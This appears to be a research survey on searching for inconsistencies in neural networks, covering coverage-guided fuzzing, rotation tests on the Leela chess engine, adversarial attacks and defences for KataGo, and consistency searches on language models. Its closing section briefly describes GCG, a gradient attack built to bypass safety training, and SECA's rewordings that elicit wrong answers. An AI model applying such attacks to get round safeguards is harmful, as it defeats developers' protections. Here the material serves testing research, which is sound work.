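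Their experiment concerns testers who already have gradients, and it agrees with the finding that DeepXplore produced fewer disagreements when it used its coverage term. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided programs with gradient attacks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. The coverage-guided programs usually made larger, visible changes. They were also less effective. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that one of them, DeepHunter, did worse than the gradient attack PGD in that study.

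*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier papers reported more faults from high-coverage test sets because the programs that raised coverage were also looking for misclassified images. Such images are spread throughout the space that coverage measures divide up, so a search aimed at errors can find them whether or not coverage rises.

None of these studies compares coverage guidance with random mutation, which is the relevant alternative for a tester without gradients. They also concern image classifiers and other vision networks.

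### Coverage guidance on language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its main results cover Google's BERT and T5 and Meta's Llama 2, which date from 2018 to 2023 and are small by current standards, with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. Four of the six tasks were classification: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, recognising equivalent questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

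The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new inputs. For the classification tasks, it used two altered versions of each of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. One version contained noise that left the model's answer unchanged, such as "Htow" for "How". The other contained similar noise that changed the answer, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage tracks errors, adding the second group to the test set should raise coverage much more than adding the first.

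Error-causing texts raised coverage only slightly more than harmless ones. In models built like Llama 2, the harmless texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the error-causing texts by 22.1. Ren and colleagues put the average difference across all measures at 0.32 points in their summary and 0.28 in their discussion of the results, but the averages they tabulate for each type of model work out at about 0.23. Whichever figure is right, nearly all of the rise comes from adding new texts rather than from the errors.

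A weak signal could still help a search that uses it thousands of times. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions kept any mutant that raised coverage and mutated it again. This table shows the results for classification.

| Measure used to keep mutants | Errors in 10,000 mutants | Gain in percentage points |
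|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | – |
| Basic neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 |
| Upper-boundary coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 4.56 |

The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the counts support the 4.56% in its abstract. In relative terms, the combined version found 29% more errors than random mutation. The gain from basic neuron coverage could easily be due to chance, since two random runs of this size would typically differ by about 50 errors. It may have helped so little because coverage was already saturated, with ordinary texts activating 99.9% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.5.

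The larger gains have two possible explanations. Coverage may direct the search towards texts that the model handles badly, or the guided versions may do better because they stack several changes on one text, while the baseline mutated only the initial texts. The version that kept mutants for any of three reasons had the most chances to stack changes, and it also found the most errors. As with TensorFuzz, a control that keeps mutants at random would separate the two explanations. Stacking may also produce false errors, because each new synonym or tense can alter the meaning a little, and after several changes the model may be right to change its answer.

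With a 29% higher yield per mutant, coverage-guided fuzzing finds more errors than random mutation in the same time only if measuring coverage lengthens the time per mutant by less than 29%. Ren and colleagues report about 265 seconds for the combined version on classification and 7,702 seconds on translation and summarisation, but give no time for random mutation.

### How much does speed contribute?

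*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) shows how much speed can matter. Most fuzzers for networks process one mutant at a time, as fuzzers for ordinary software do. Graphics processors can run a network on many inputs at once, so Zhang and Sui rewrote every step of the fuzzing loop to handle a whole batch. Their fuzzer looked for violations of the invariance rule that an image's label must stay the same under any change within set limits.

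Zhang and Sui tested six image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters each. The batched fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many mutants per second as the one-at-a-time version. On traffic signs, it found 75,208 violations while the slower version found 19,229, despite having less time per image. It had 60 seconds for each batch of 14 or 15 images, and the slower version had 60 seconds for each image. Both versions activated 100% of the neurons, so neuron coverage cannot explain the difference. Zhang and Sui attribute it mainly to speed. The benefit was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where the batched fuzzer was about 40 times as fast but found only 1.5 times as many violations.

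These results don't show what coverage contributed, because every version used it. Coverage probably played a small part in the search, because a violation counted ten times as much as new coverage in selecting what to mutate next, and about half of the mutation steps followed gradients.

### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Coverage may still be a useful measure of how varied a set of tests is. Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied, real texts with sets made from a few texts and many slightly altered copies. They expected the real texts to have the highest coverage and a larger set of copies to have more than a smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Coverage also distinguished texts of a single class from an even mix of two classes in 30 of 33 cases. Most failures involved covariance-based measures or low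 thresholds at which coverage was almost complete. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose which texts to label when labelling is expensive.

Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the first of these tests, which Yuan and colleagues had earlier used with images. Noisy copies that look redundant to a person may still produce diverse activations in a network. To check this, they made large test sets by adding noise to 100 photographs and compared the activations with those from the full set. When they picked the 100 at random or to represent the whole set, the activations stayed close to those of the full set. When all 100 came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was more than 100 times as large. A set of noisy copies can therefore produce diverse activations, depending on which images it starts from.

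The variety of faults a search finds also matters. The 75,208 violations on traffic signs came from at most 45 starting images, more than 1,600 per image, so many may reflect the same fault. A tester would learn more from 50 violations caused by different faults than from thousands caused by the same one. Coverage guidance might help by spreading the search out, but we can't tell from a raw count of violations whether it does.

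Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by real or planted faults instead. In one experiment, they made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier with a tool that imitates developers' mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and adversarially altered copies that did not change the original classifier's answers exposed 46. Counting the faulty versions exposed by inputs from guided and unguided fuzzers would show whether coverage guidance finds faults that random mutation misses.

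## How does search find contradictory evaluations in chess and Go engines?

The best chess and Go engines play far better than any person, but people can still recognise some pairs of positions that must have the same value. Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find such pairs that a chess engine values differently. In Go, researchers have searched for harmless changes to a position that mislead an engine and have trained opponents that beat it.

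### Why rotating the board must not change the evaluation

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes promising moves and estimates the outcome, and a tree search then looks ahead along those moves. The more nodes (positions) the search examines, the better Leela plays.

Leela evaluates a position with a number from −1 to 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so the evaluation equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position with a 30% chance of a win, 60% of a draw and 10% of a loss gets 0.2. A guaranteed draw gets 0, and so does a position with equal chances of winning and losing.

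Rotating the board by 180° moves a piece from a1 to h8. Kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move the same way in every direction, so every legal move has a counterpart on the rotated board, and both positions must have the same result with best play. This holds only for positions without pawns, which move in only one direction, and without castling rights, which require the king and rook to be on their original squares. In one such position, rotation changed Leela's estimate of White's winning chances from 1% to 71%.

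### One board in the genetic algorithm

Pawnless boards with several pieces are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated them at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. They then searched for violations with a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that both mutates single boards and combines parts of two. A board's violation score is the gap between Leela's evaluations of the board and of its 180° rotation.

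A population has 1,000 boards. Suppose that on one of them each side has a king, queen, rook and knight, and Leela evaluates the board at 0.31 and its rotation at 0.12. The violation score is the difference, 0.19. The algorithm picks each parent by drawing a few boards at random and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called tournament selection. If it draws this board with two others that score 0.02 and 0.07, this board becomes a parent.

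Suppose the second parent has bishops where the first has knights. Crossover swaps a pair of matching pieces, one of each colour, between the two boards, so the first board has two bishops instead of two knights. A mutation then moves White's rook from d4 to d5. If Leela evaluates the new board at 0.58 and its rotation at 0.04, the score is the difference, 0.54, and the board is likely to win tournaments in the next generation. Another mutation of the same board might score 0.01 and would probably leave no descendants.

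The algorithm can also mutate a position by moving a piece to any empty square, playing a legal move that captures nothing, changing whose turn it is, or replacing one type of piece with another for both players. It can reflect the board or rotate it by 90°, 180° or 270°. A 180° rotation can't raise the score because it only swaps the two boards in the comparison, but a 90° rotation gives Leela two new boards to evaluate.

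The algorithm restarts with a new random population after at most 20 generations, and continues until it has analysed 50,000 boards. Twenty generations cover about 20,000 boards, so the search needs at least three populations. Restarting matters because a population can fill up with relatives of one good board and stop improving.

### Random sampling against directed search

Fluri and colleagues ran the search three times, with Leela examining 1,600 nodes per evaluation, and compared it with random sampling. The table shows the share of boards with a gap above each threshold.

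| Gap above | Random sampling | Search, run 1 | Search, run 2 | Search, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

Random sampling needed about 2,000 boards to find each gap above 0.5, while the three searches needed about 500, 200 and 330. But the search found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling did.

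Optimisation could produce this pattern. A very large gap is most likely when the result depends on one hard-to-find sequence of moves, which Leela finds on one board but misses on its rotation. Selection fills the population with variants of such positions. Leela may find the sequence on both boards or neither for most variants, so the gap is close to zero, but on only one board for a few, where the gap is huge. Random boards may include more positions that are merely unclear, where the two estimates differ slightly. The published totals can't confirm this explanation.

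The comparison may also have favoured random sampling. Fluri and colleagues' main experiment on random boards compared each board with seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest gap. The genetic algorithm used only the 180° rotation, so each board had one chance to show a gap instead of seven.

This difference may also explain why two versions of the paper give different results. In the first version, the search found up to 40 times as many failures as random sampling, with gaps above 0.5 on 0.4% of searched boards and 0.01% of random ones. In the final version, the largest advantage in run 1 is ninefold, for gaps above 0.75. The search results hardly changed, but the random baseline rose from 0.01% to 0.05% for gaps above 0.5, and from 3.7% to 15.0% for gaps above 0.05. The new baseline would have reduced the original 40-fold advantage to eightfold. In the first version, the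 search also found more gaps above 0.05 than random sampling did, 9.3% against 3.7%.

Between the first version and the final one, the baseline rose four- to fivefold for most thresholds. This may be because the first version scored random boards on the 180° rotation alone and the final version scored them on all seven changes, which could have raised the baseline up to about sevenfold. If so, each random board required eight evaluations by Leela and each searched board only two, so the search's advantage per evaluation would be about four times as large as the final table suggests.

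Whichever baseline is right, the ratios for the rarest gaps are imprecise. A figure rounded to 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the advantage calculated as ninefold could be anywhere from about sixfold to nineteenfold. Many of the roughly 100 to 250 boards with gaps above 0.5 in each search may also be related to one another and expose the same weakness.

### Was the engine playing at a superhuman level?

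The experiments are meant to show that even a superhuman engine contradicts itself, but a chess player objected online that Leela might not be superhuman at the settings used. Leela's evaluations become precise only as it examines more nodes. Most of the tests allowed it 400 nodes, and the adversarial search allowed 1,600. On an ordinary home computer, the player's copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions of one published example after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The player thought it odd that the project used days of computing time but didn't give Leela a few seconds for each position.

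The researchers replied with estimates of Leela's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A 2021 version was rated roughly 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000, both higher than any human player. They added that people who work on Leela considered newer versions likely to be superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. After a private discussion with one of them, the objector accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with between several hundred and 1,600 nodes, though probably not with one node.

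This retraction settles the question of playing strength, but more computing time can still remove a particular error. The violations show mistakes at the tested setting, and some would disappear if the engine examined more nodes.

An earlier study found that Stockfish, the most widely used chess engine, gave inconsistent evaluations of equivalent positions. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) reproduced this result under the original conditions, but criticised the search as very shallow, at only 10 plies (a ply is one move by one player). It also noted that the dataset included randomly generated positions and checkmate problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the replication found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games.

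### Do errors on artificial boards matter?

Leela learned from games, which rarely contain pawnless boards with randomly placed pieces. Mutation and selection can take the boards even further from real play, because selection favors any position that produces inconsistent evaluations, however unlikely it is to occur. The rotation rule still holds on these boards, so each violation is a real error, but an engine could make many such errors without losing more games.

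Other tests by Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. One checked that Leela's evaluation barely changed after its recommended move was played, since an evaluation should already assume that both players will make their best moves. Random sampling found changes of more than 0.5 in 0.02% of these positions, or about 80. In one, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

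Leela also makes serious errors in positions that people have reached. These tests didn't use the genetic algorithm, so its advantage over random sampling has been shown only on the artificial boards. A search limited to realistic positions might have a smaller advantage, because it would rule out many of the mutations.

Language models break the rotation rule so often that testers don't need a search to find violations. Hu and colleagues asked six models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and their rotations. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often called legal rotated positions illegal. In 223 pairs, the original position still had castling rights, so the two positions were only approximately equivalent. But Stockfish's evaluations of each pair differed by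 at most 0.8 of a pawn, much less than the gaps in the models' answers.

### Searching for pointless stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for stones that don't affect the game but change an engine's output. Their consistency rule is that adding such a "meaningless" stone should not make the engine switch from recommending a good move to recommending a losing one.

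The rules of Go don't define a meaningless stone, so Lan and colleagues used KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, to identify them with 800 steps of tree search. They counted a stone as meaningless if placing it changed a player's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. Their search added either one stone or one of each colour, and only inside territory that already belonged to a player. People can usually see that such stones are pointless.

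The target engine fails if its move is sound in the original position but loses the game in the altered one. Lan and colleagues also tested whether the extra stones changed the target's estimate of who was winning. The same stones could mislead the examiner in both tests, so the researchers made it consider the best move from the original position when it evaluated the altered one.

An average game gave about 600,000 altered positions, far too many to check with the slow examiner. Lan and colleagues made the search faster by working backwards from the end of each game. A stone that matters late in the game usually matters earlier too, so once the examiner had found that a stone in a certain place mattered, the search could skip that place in all earlier positions.

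The second method uses the target's quick evaluations to rule out most altered positions. Let V be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning and v the target's, with s the original position and s′ the altered one. In a successful test, the examiner's two estimates differ by at most 0.1, while the target's estimate for s′ differs from the examiner's by at least 0.5. Together, these conditions imply

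|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The examiner has already computed V(s), so the program needs only the target's estimate for s′ to check this inequality. If the difference between the two values is below 0.4, the altered position can't succeed and the examiner doesn't need to evaluate it. This check removed more than 99% of candidates, and the complete method was usually over 100 times as fast as checking them all.

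The adversarial search tested KataGo at several settings on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, had played against itself. When KataGo used 50 search steps per move, adding up to two meaningless stones led it to choose a losing move in 13 games and to misjudge who was winning in 11. In one position, KataGo chose a move that captured a large group of white stones. After the adversarial search added two stones at distant edges of the board, KataGo gave up the capture to save four of its own stones. KataGo made fewer of these mistakes when it used more search steps.

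Fifty steps may be just short of superhuman play, since *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for a later KataGo network at 64.

Amateur players checked 100 of the findings. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after longer thought and discussion. They could see that all of the new moves were mistakes when the target used its neural network alone, but could confirm only 70% when it also used tree search, partly because looking ahead made the errors less obvious. These findings therefore depend more on the examiner's judgement than chess rotations do, since anyone can check a rotation from the rules.

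Some of the failures occur because KataGo receives the recent moves as well as the board, and Lan and colleagues found that its recommendations depended too heavily on the last move. Averaging the network's recommendations over two orders of the same moves reduced the success rate of the one-stone search from 84% to 58%, and that of the two-stone search from 100% to 89%.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, consider these tests unrealistic. The altered history implies that KataGo chose to play a pointless stone on its previous turn. An attacker who could force an opponent's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This objection is strong if the aim is to show how someone could beat KataGo, but it matters less for finding errors, because a position can be legal and have a clear best move however the players reached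 it.

### Finding errors by winning games

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a Go program meant only to beat one particular opponent. The rules of Go decide who wins, so this method needs neither a consistency rule nor an examiner. If a program defeats a superhuman engine but can be beaten by amateurs, the engine must have a serious weakness.

The adversary starts with a randomly initialised network and plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run that network on any position, but doesn't require access to its weights or gradients. Training begins against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves to stronger ones as the adversary starts to win.

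The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without tree search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Lan and colleagues objected that people usually remove dead stones before scoring, and that KataGo would win if the games were scored that way. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when this could change the result, and trained a new adversary against the modified engine.

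The new adversary exploits a different weakness: it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unmodified KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

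During these games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before, and then predicts a loss. This is a contradiction, like the sharp drop in Leela's estimate after its recommended rook move, because either KataGo's earlier evaluation was wrong or one of its moves was a mistake. A tester could look for such drops in ordinary games, but the adversary is designed to cause them.

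A contradictory pair of evaluations identifies the position the engine misjudged, but doesn't show that the error would make it lose a game. An adversarial policy shows that an opponent can exploit the error, but someone must then study the games to find where the engine went wrong. Training the policy can also take a lot of computing. The ring-capturing adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. All of Fluri and colleagues' experiments on Leela took 73.5 GPU-days, though on a newer type of processor.

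### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions where an opponent was carrying out the ring attack as starting points for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 steps.

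Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. For the first alternative, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each engine.

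| Defended engine | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three attacks in the table captured rings. The result for the transformer rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training through self-play is responsible. An engine that plays only opponents like itself may never need to learn to protect a ring.

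Training on known attacks made new ones harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used for the defended KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but only 4% when it used 4,096.

The search for new attacks also revealed a weakness that did not involve rings. An adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 steps by setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone immediately, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prohibited the move.

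People find the different ring attacks about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to resist the variants it had trained on, but not new ones. Testing a repair therefore requires a new search against the repaired engine, because replaying the old attacks shows only whether it can resist those.

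## How can a search work on text, where inputs cannot be changed smoothly?

A pixel's brightness can change by 1%, but the smallest edit to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a word or character, which often changes the sentence's meaning or turns it into nonsense. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, give the example of asking for the value of p in 24 = 2p. Changing one character gives 24 = 3p, which has a different answer. A model that answers 12 to the first question and 8 to the second has not contradicted itself. A consistency test works only if the edit preserves the relation between the inputs, and most random edits to text do not.

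Language models represent each token (a word or part of one) as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A gradient shows which way to move those numbers to raise a violation score, but a small step in that direction usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. *SPARTA* (2025) describes a method that temporarily allows such points. It replaces each word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with penalties for losing fluency or similarity to the original. *SPARTA* itself uses a different method, which searches the internal space of a text autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and rebuilds a sentence from it.

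A simpler solution is to let a person, a set of grammatical rules or a second language model write the new sentences. The search then uses numbers from the target model only to decide what to change and which versions to keep.

### Paraphrasing the fact with the most attention

Fluri and colleagues tried this on a classifier that judges whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case is a list of facts in ordinary prose. LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 language model for legal text, converts each fact into a vector, and a small network that Fluri and colleagues trained combines the vectors into a verdict. The classifier was right on 82% of the test cases. The consistency rule is that rewording one fact must not change the verdict.

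The small network contains an attention layer, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the facts' vectors in proportion to these weights. Suppose one fact has a weight of 0.6 and another has 0.02. If the weights stay fixed, changing the first fact's vector moves the total 30 times as far as making the same change to the second's. A tester who can read the weights therefore has a reason to start with the fact that has the largest weight.

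Fluri and colleagues compared this choice with a random one on 500 cases. For the random test, they picked ten facts per case at random and had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase each one three times, changing one fact at a time. The verdict flipped only in cases where the classifier had been close to 50%. For the white-box test, they paraphrased only the fact with the highest attention weight, also three times. This flipped 50% of the "no violation" verdicts and 7% of the "violation" verdicts. The classifier's accuracy, precision and recall imply that it predicts "no violation" in about a quarter of cases, so roughly 18% of all verdicts flipped.

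The lopsided result suggests that unfamiliar wording pushes this classifier towards "violation". The paper's sample paraphrases replace "the first applicant" with "the primary petitioner" or "the initial petitioner". The meaning is the same, so a changed verdict is still an error, but the classifier may be reacting more to the unusual vocabulary than to the fact itself.

Another difference between the two tests may exaggerate the benefit of attention. In the random test, Fluri and colleagues excluded short facts. They also excluded each case's opening fact, because it is nearly identical in every case and a paraphrase would look unlike the training data. They don't mention either exclusion for the white-box test. If the opening fact often had the highest weight, some of the flips may come from paraphrasing a sentence the classifier had almost always seen in the same form.

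### What attention weights show

An attention weight measures how much of a vector enters a sum, not how much the vector affects the answer, so a fact can have a large weight without pushing the verdict either way. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in language classifiers were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), Jain and Wallace also compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output moves when one part of the input is removed, and found no consistent correlation.

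Other researchers replied that Jain and Wallace had assumed too much. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the learned weights may carry information. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the item with the highest weight often mattered more than one with a lower weight, but in many cases it had little effect, and attention ranked items poorly by importance. Attention seemed more helpful when the network had not yet mixed the items with their context. LEGAL-BERT encodes each fact separately before the attention layer, which may be why the weights were useful there.

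A search can use attention without settling this debate. If the weights are highest on an unimportant fact, the tester wastes a few queries, but a flipped verdict is a violation however the tester found it, provided the paraphrase is sound. For a search, it matters whether attention finds more flips than other guides do, and Fluri and colleagues compared it only with random choice. Leave-one-out scores would be a natural comparison. They require 40 extra queries for a case with 40 facts, but only need access to the classifier's outputs.

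### Searching for sentences that break a rule of logic

Paraphrasing is risky because it can change the meaning. Some rules of logic hold for any sentences, so a search that tests those rules can edit the sentences freely. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, used such rules to test models of natural language inference, which decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral label). One rule is that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Another is that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

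Each rule has the form "if the body is true, the head is true". The violation score is the amount by which the model's probability for the body exceeds its probability for the head:

score(S) = max(0, p(body) − p(head)),

where S is the set of sentences. For the contradiction rule, this becomes

score(A, B) = max(0, p(A contradicts B) − p(B contradicts A)).

When the body has two conditions, as in transitivity, the score uses the smaller of their probabilities. The sentences still change in jumps, but the score can take any value from 0 to 1, so it can guide the search.

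The search begins with sentences from the training data or from a language model. It then changes a word, removes a phrase, or inserts a phrase from another sentence. To filter out gibberish, a separate language model estimates how probable the text is, and the search looks for the S that maximises

score(S), subject to log p(S) ≥ τ,

where p(S) is that estimate and τ is a threshold. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its text describes a limit on how improbable the sentences may be.)

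One search started with "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". The model treated the two orders almost alike, and the score was 0.01. The search then replaced "pushing" with "carrying" in the second sentence. The model put the probability of a contradiction at 0.93 when the edited sentence was the premise and at about 0.01 when the sentences were swapped, so the score rose to 0.92.

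The language model removes ungrammatical text more reliably than absurd text. For example, another finding includes the sentence "A dog is hosting an event", which is fluent but unlikely to come up in practice.

Minervini and Riedel report that the search was especially effective, but they print only a handful of examples and give no success rate or comparison with random edits. Their figures instead show how often the models broke the rules on ordinary sentences. They counted violations of the contradiction rule and of two others: if A entails B, or is neutral towards it, then B does not contradict A. Each of the three rules is broken when the model predicts a contradiction in one order but not in the other. Adding up the counts gives the share of all 549,367 training pairs for which this happened.

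| Model | Accuracy on test pairs | Contradiction in one order only |
|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81.0% | 25.2% |
| DAM | 86.3% | 12.7% |
| ESIM | 87.3% | 7.5% |

These networks date from 2016 and 2017, and a tester hardly needed a search to find their inconsistencies. The more accurate models were also more consistent, although DAM and ESIM differed by only one point in accuracy and by much more in consistency.

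The violation score was also a good way to find errors. Minervini and Riedel selected the 100 test pairs on which DAM had the highest scores and labelled the reversed versions by hand. DAM was right on only 47.4% of these questions. This is about what we would expect, because a model that breaks the rule gets at least one of the two answers wrong. On the same questions, ESIM's accuracy fell to 72.4% and cBiLSTM's to 56.3%. Violations found on one model can therefore be worth trying on another, which may help a tester who has access to the internals of an open model but not to those of the target. However, all three models were trained on the same dataset, so they may share more weaknesses than unrelated models would.

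When Minervini and Riedel trained DAM to avoid violations the search generated, its accuracy on the difficult questions rose to 83.3%. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set rose only from 86.3% to 86.4%, so a standard test would have shown almost none of the improvement.

### Working backwards from a contradiction

Some models also write a reason for each answer. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs of reasons that contradict each other. They wrote the contradictory reason first and then looked for an input that would produce it, rather than editing an input and hoping for a contradiction. Their target was a small network for natural language inference that wrote a reason and then chose a label from that reason alone.

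The search has four steps:

1. Get an explanation from the target. For the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the target predicted entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside."
2. Write statements that contradict the explanation. A program deletes "not" where it occurs, or moves the key terms into a sentence pattern typical of another label. Here, one result is "Snowboarding is not done outside."
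3. Give the premise and the contradictory statement to a reverse model, which Camburu and colleagues had trained to reconstruct a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. It proposed "The guy is outside."
4. Put the original premise and the new hypothesis to the target. It predicted a contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside." This matches a statement from step 2, so the program records a violation.

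The search keeps the premise fixed because an explanation may refer to it. "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" contradict each other only if they describe the same image. But most explanations in this task don't depend on the premise, and Camburu and colleagues note that the search could have varied it too. The hypothesis can change completely, so the search doesn't depend on paraphrases. It doesn't need gradients either, because the reverse model directs it towards promising inputs.

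Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, of which 540 were distinct. They read 100 of these and judged that 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic. Most of the unrealistic ones repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." At that rate, about 443 of the distinct pairs are realistic, or 4.5 for every 100 test examples. The method probably missed other contradictions, because it counted one only when the new explanation matched a prepared statement word for word.

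Camburu and colleagues found no contradictions when they looked by hand, even though their adversarial search had found some about women and snowboarding. They read the explanations for the first 50 test examples, for 20 of the 1,150 examples that mentioned a woman, and for all 16 that mentioned snowboarding. These samples are small, but they show that a model can easily look consistent to someone reading its ordinary output.

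Two contradictory explanations don't prove that either label is wrong. The target may have reached both labels through sound reasoning and described it badly, or it may have accurately described faulty reasoning. For this target, though, a wrong label is also likely, because the label depends only on the explanation.

In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) improved the second step. Their program also adds "not", swaps adjectives and adverbs for their opposites, and replaces a final noun with an unrelated one, using a public database of common-sense facts. They compared the two versions on WT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters.

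| | Original search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements tried | 24 million | 88,000 |
| Contradictions found | 384 | 1,494 |
| Test examples with at least one contradiction | 2.19% | 12.88% |
| Time | 10 days | 40 minutes |

The improved search found one contradiction per 59 statements, while the earlier search found one per 62,500. Both searches targeted the same model, so all of the gain came from choosing better candidates. A low yield may therefore reflect a weak search as much as a consistent model. Jang and colleagues also found that better explanations were not always more consistent. On common-sense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations above those of an older model, but the search found contradictions in 0.95% of examples for WT5-base and 0.42% for the older model.

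### White-box search on current language models

Little published work uses the internals of current language models to search for contradictions, and most of it covers small open models. Much of it adapts GCG, a 2023 gradient attack designed to bypass safety training. For each position in a prompt, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would most raise the chance of a chosen reply, and then tests the best candidates. The estimates are imprecise because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

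Liang and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, SECA, on multiple-choice questions. In each round of SECA, one language model rewords the question, and the program keeps the versions that most increase the target's probability of giving a particular wrong answer. Another model rejects versions that change the question's meaning, although two human annotators agreed with it on only 77% and 68% of the rewordings it accepted. SECA uses the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. The table shows how often at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong answer with a false or unfaithful explanation.

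| Target model | Original question | GCG | SECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 6.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 9.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 0.6% | 36.9% |

GCG did worse than leaving the question unchanged, and 96% to 98% of its prompts no longer meant the same thing as the original question. This version of GCG added a string of gibberish to the question, which is a poor way to look for consistency violations. The high figures for the original questions show that repeated attempts account for many of SECA's successes on the two Llama models.

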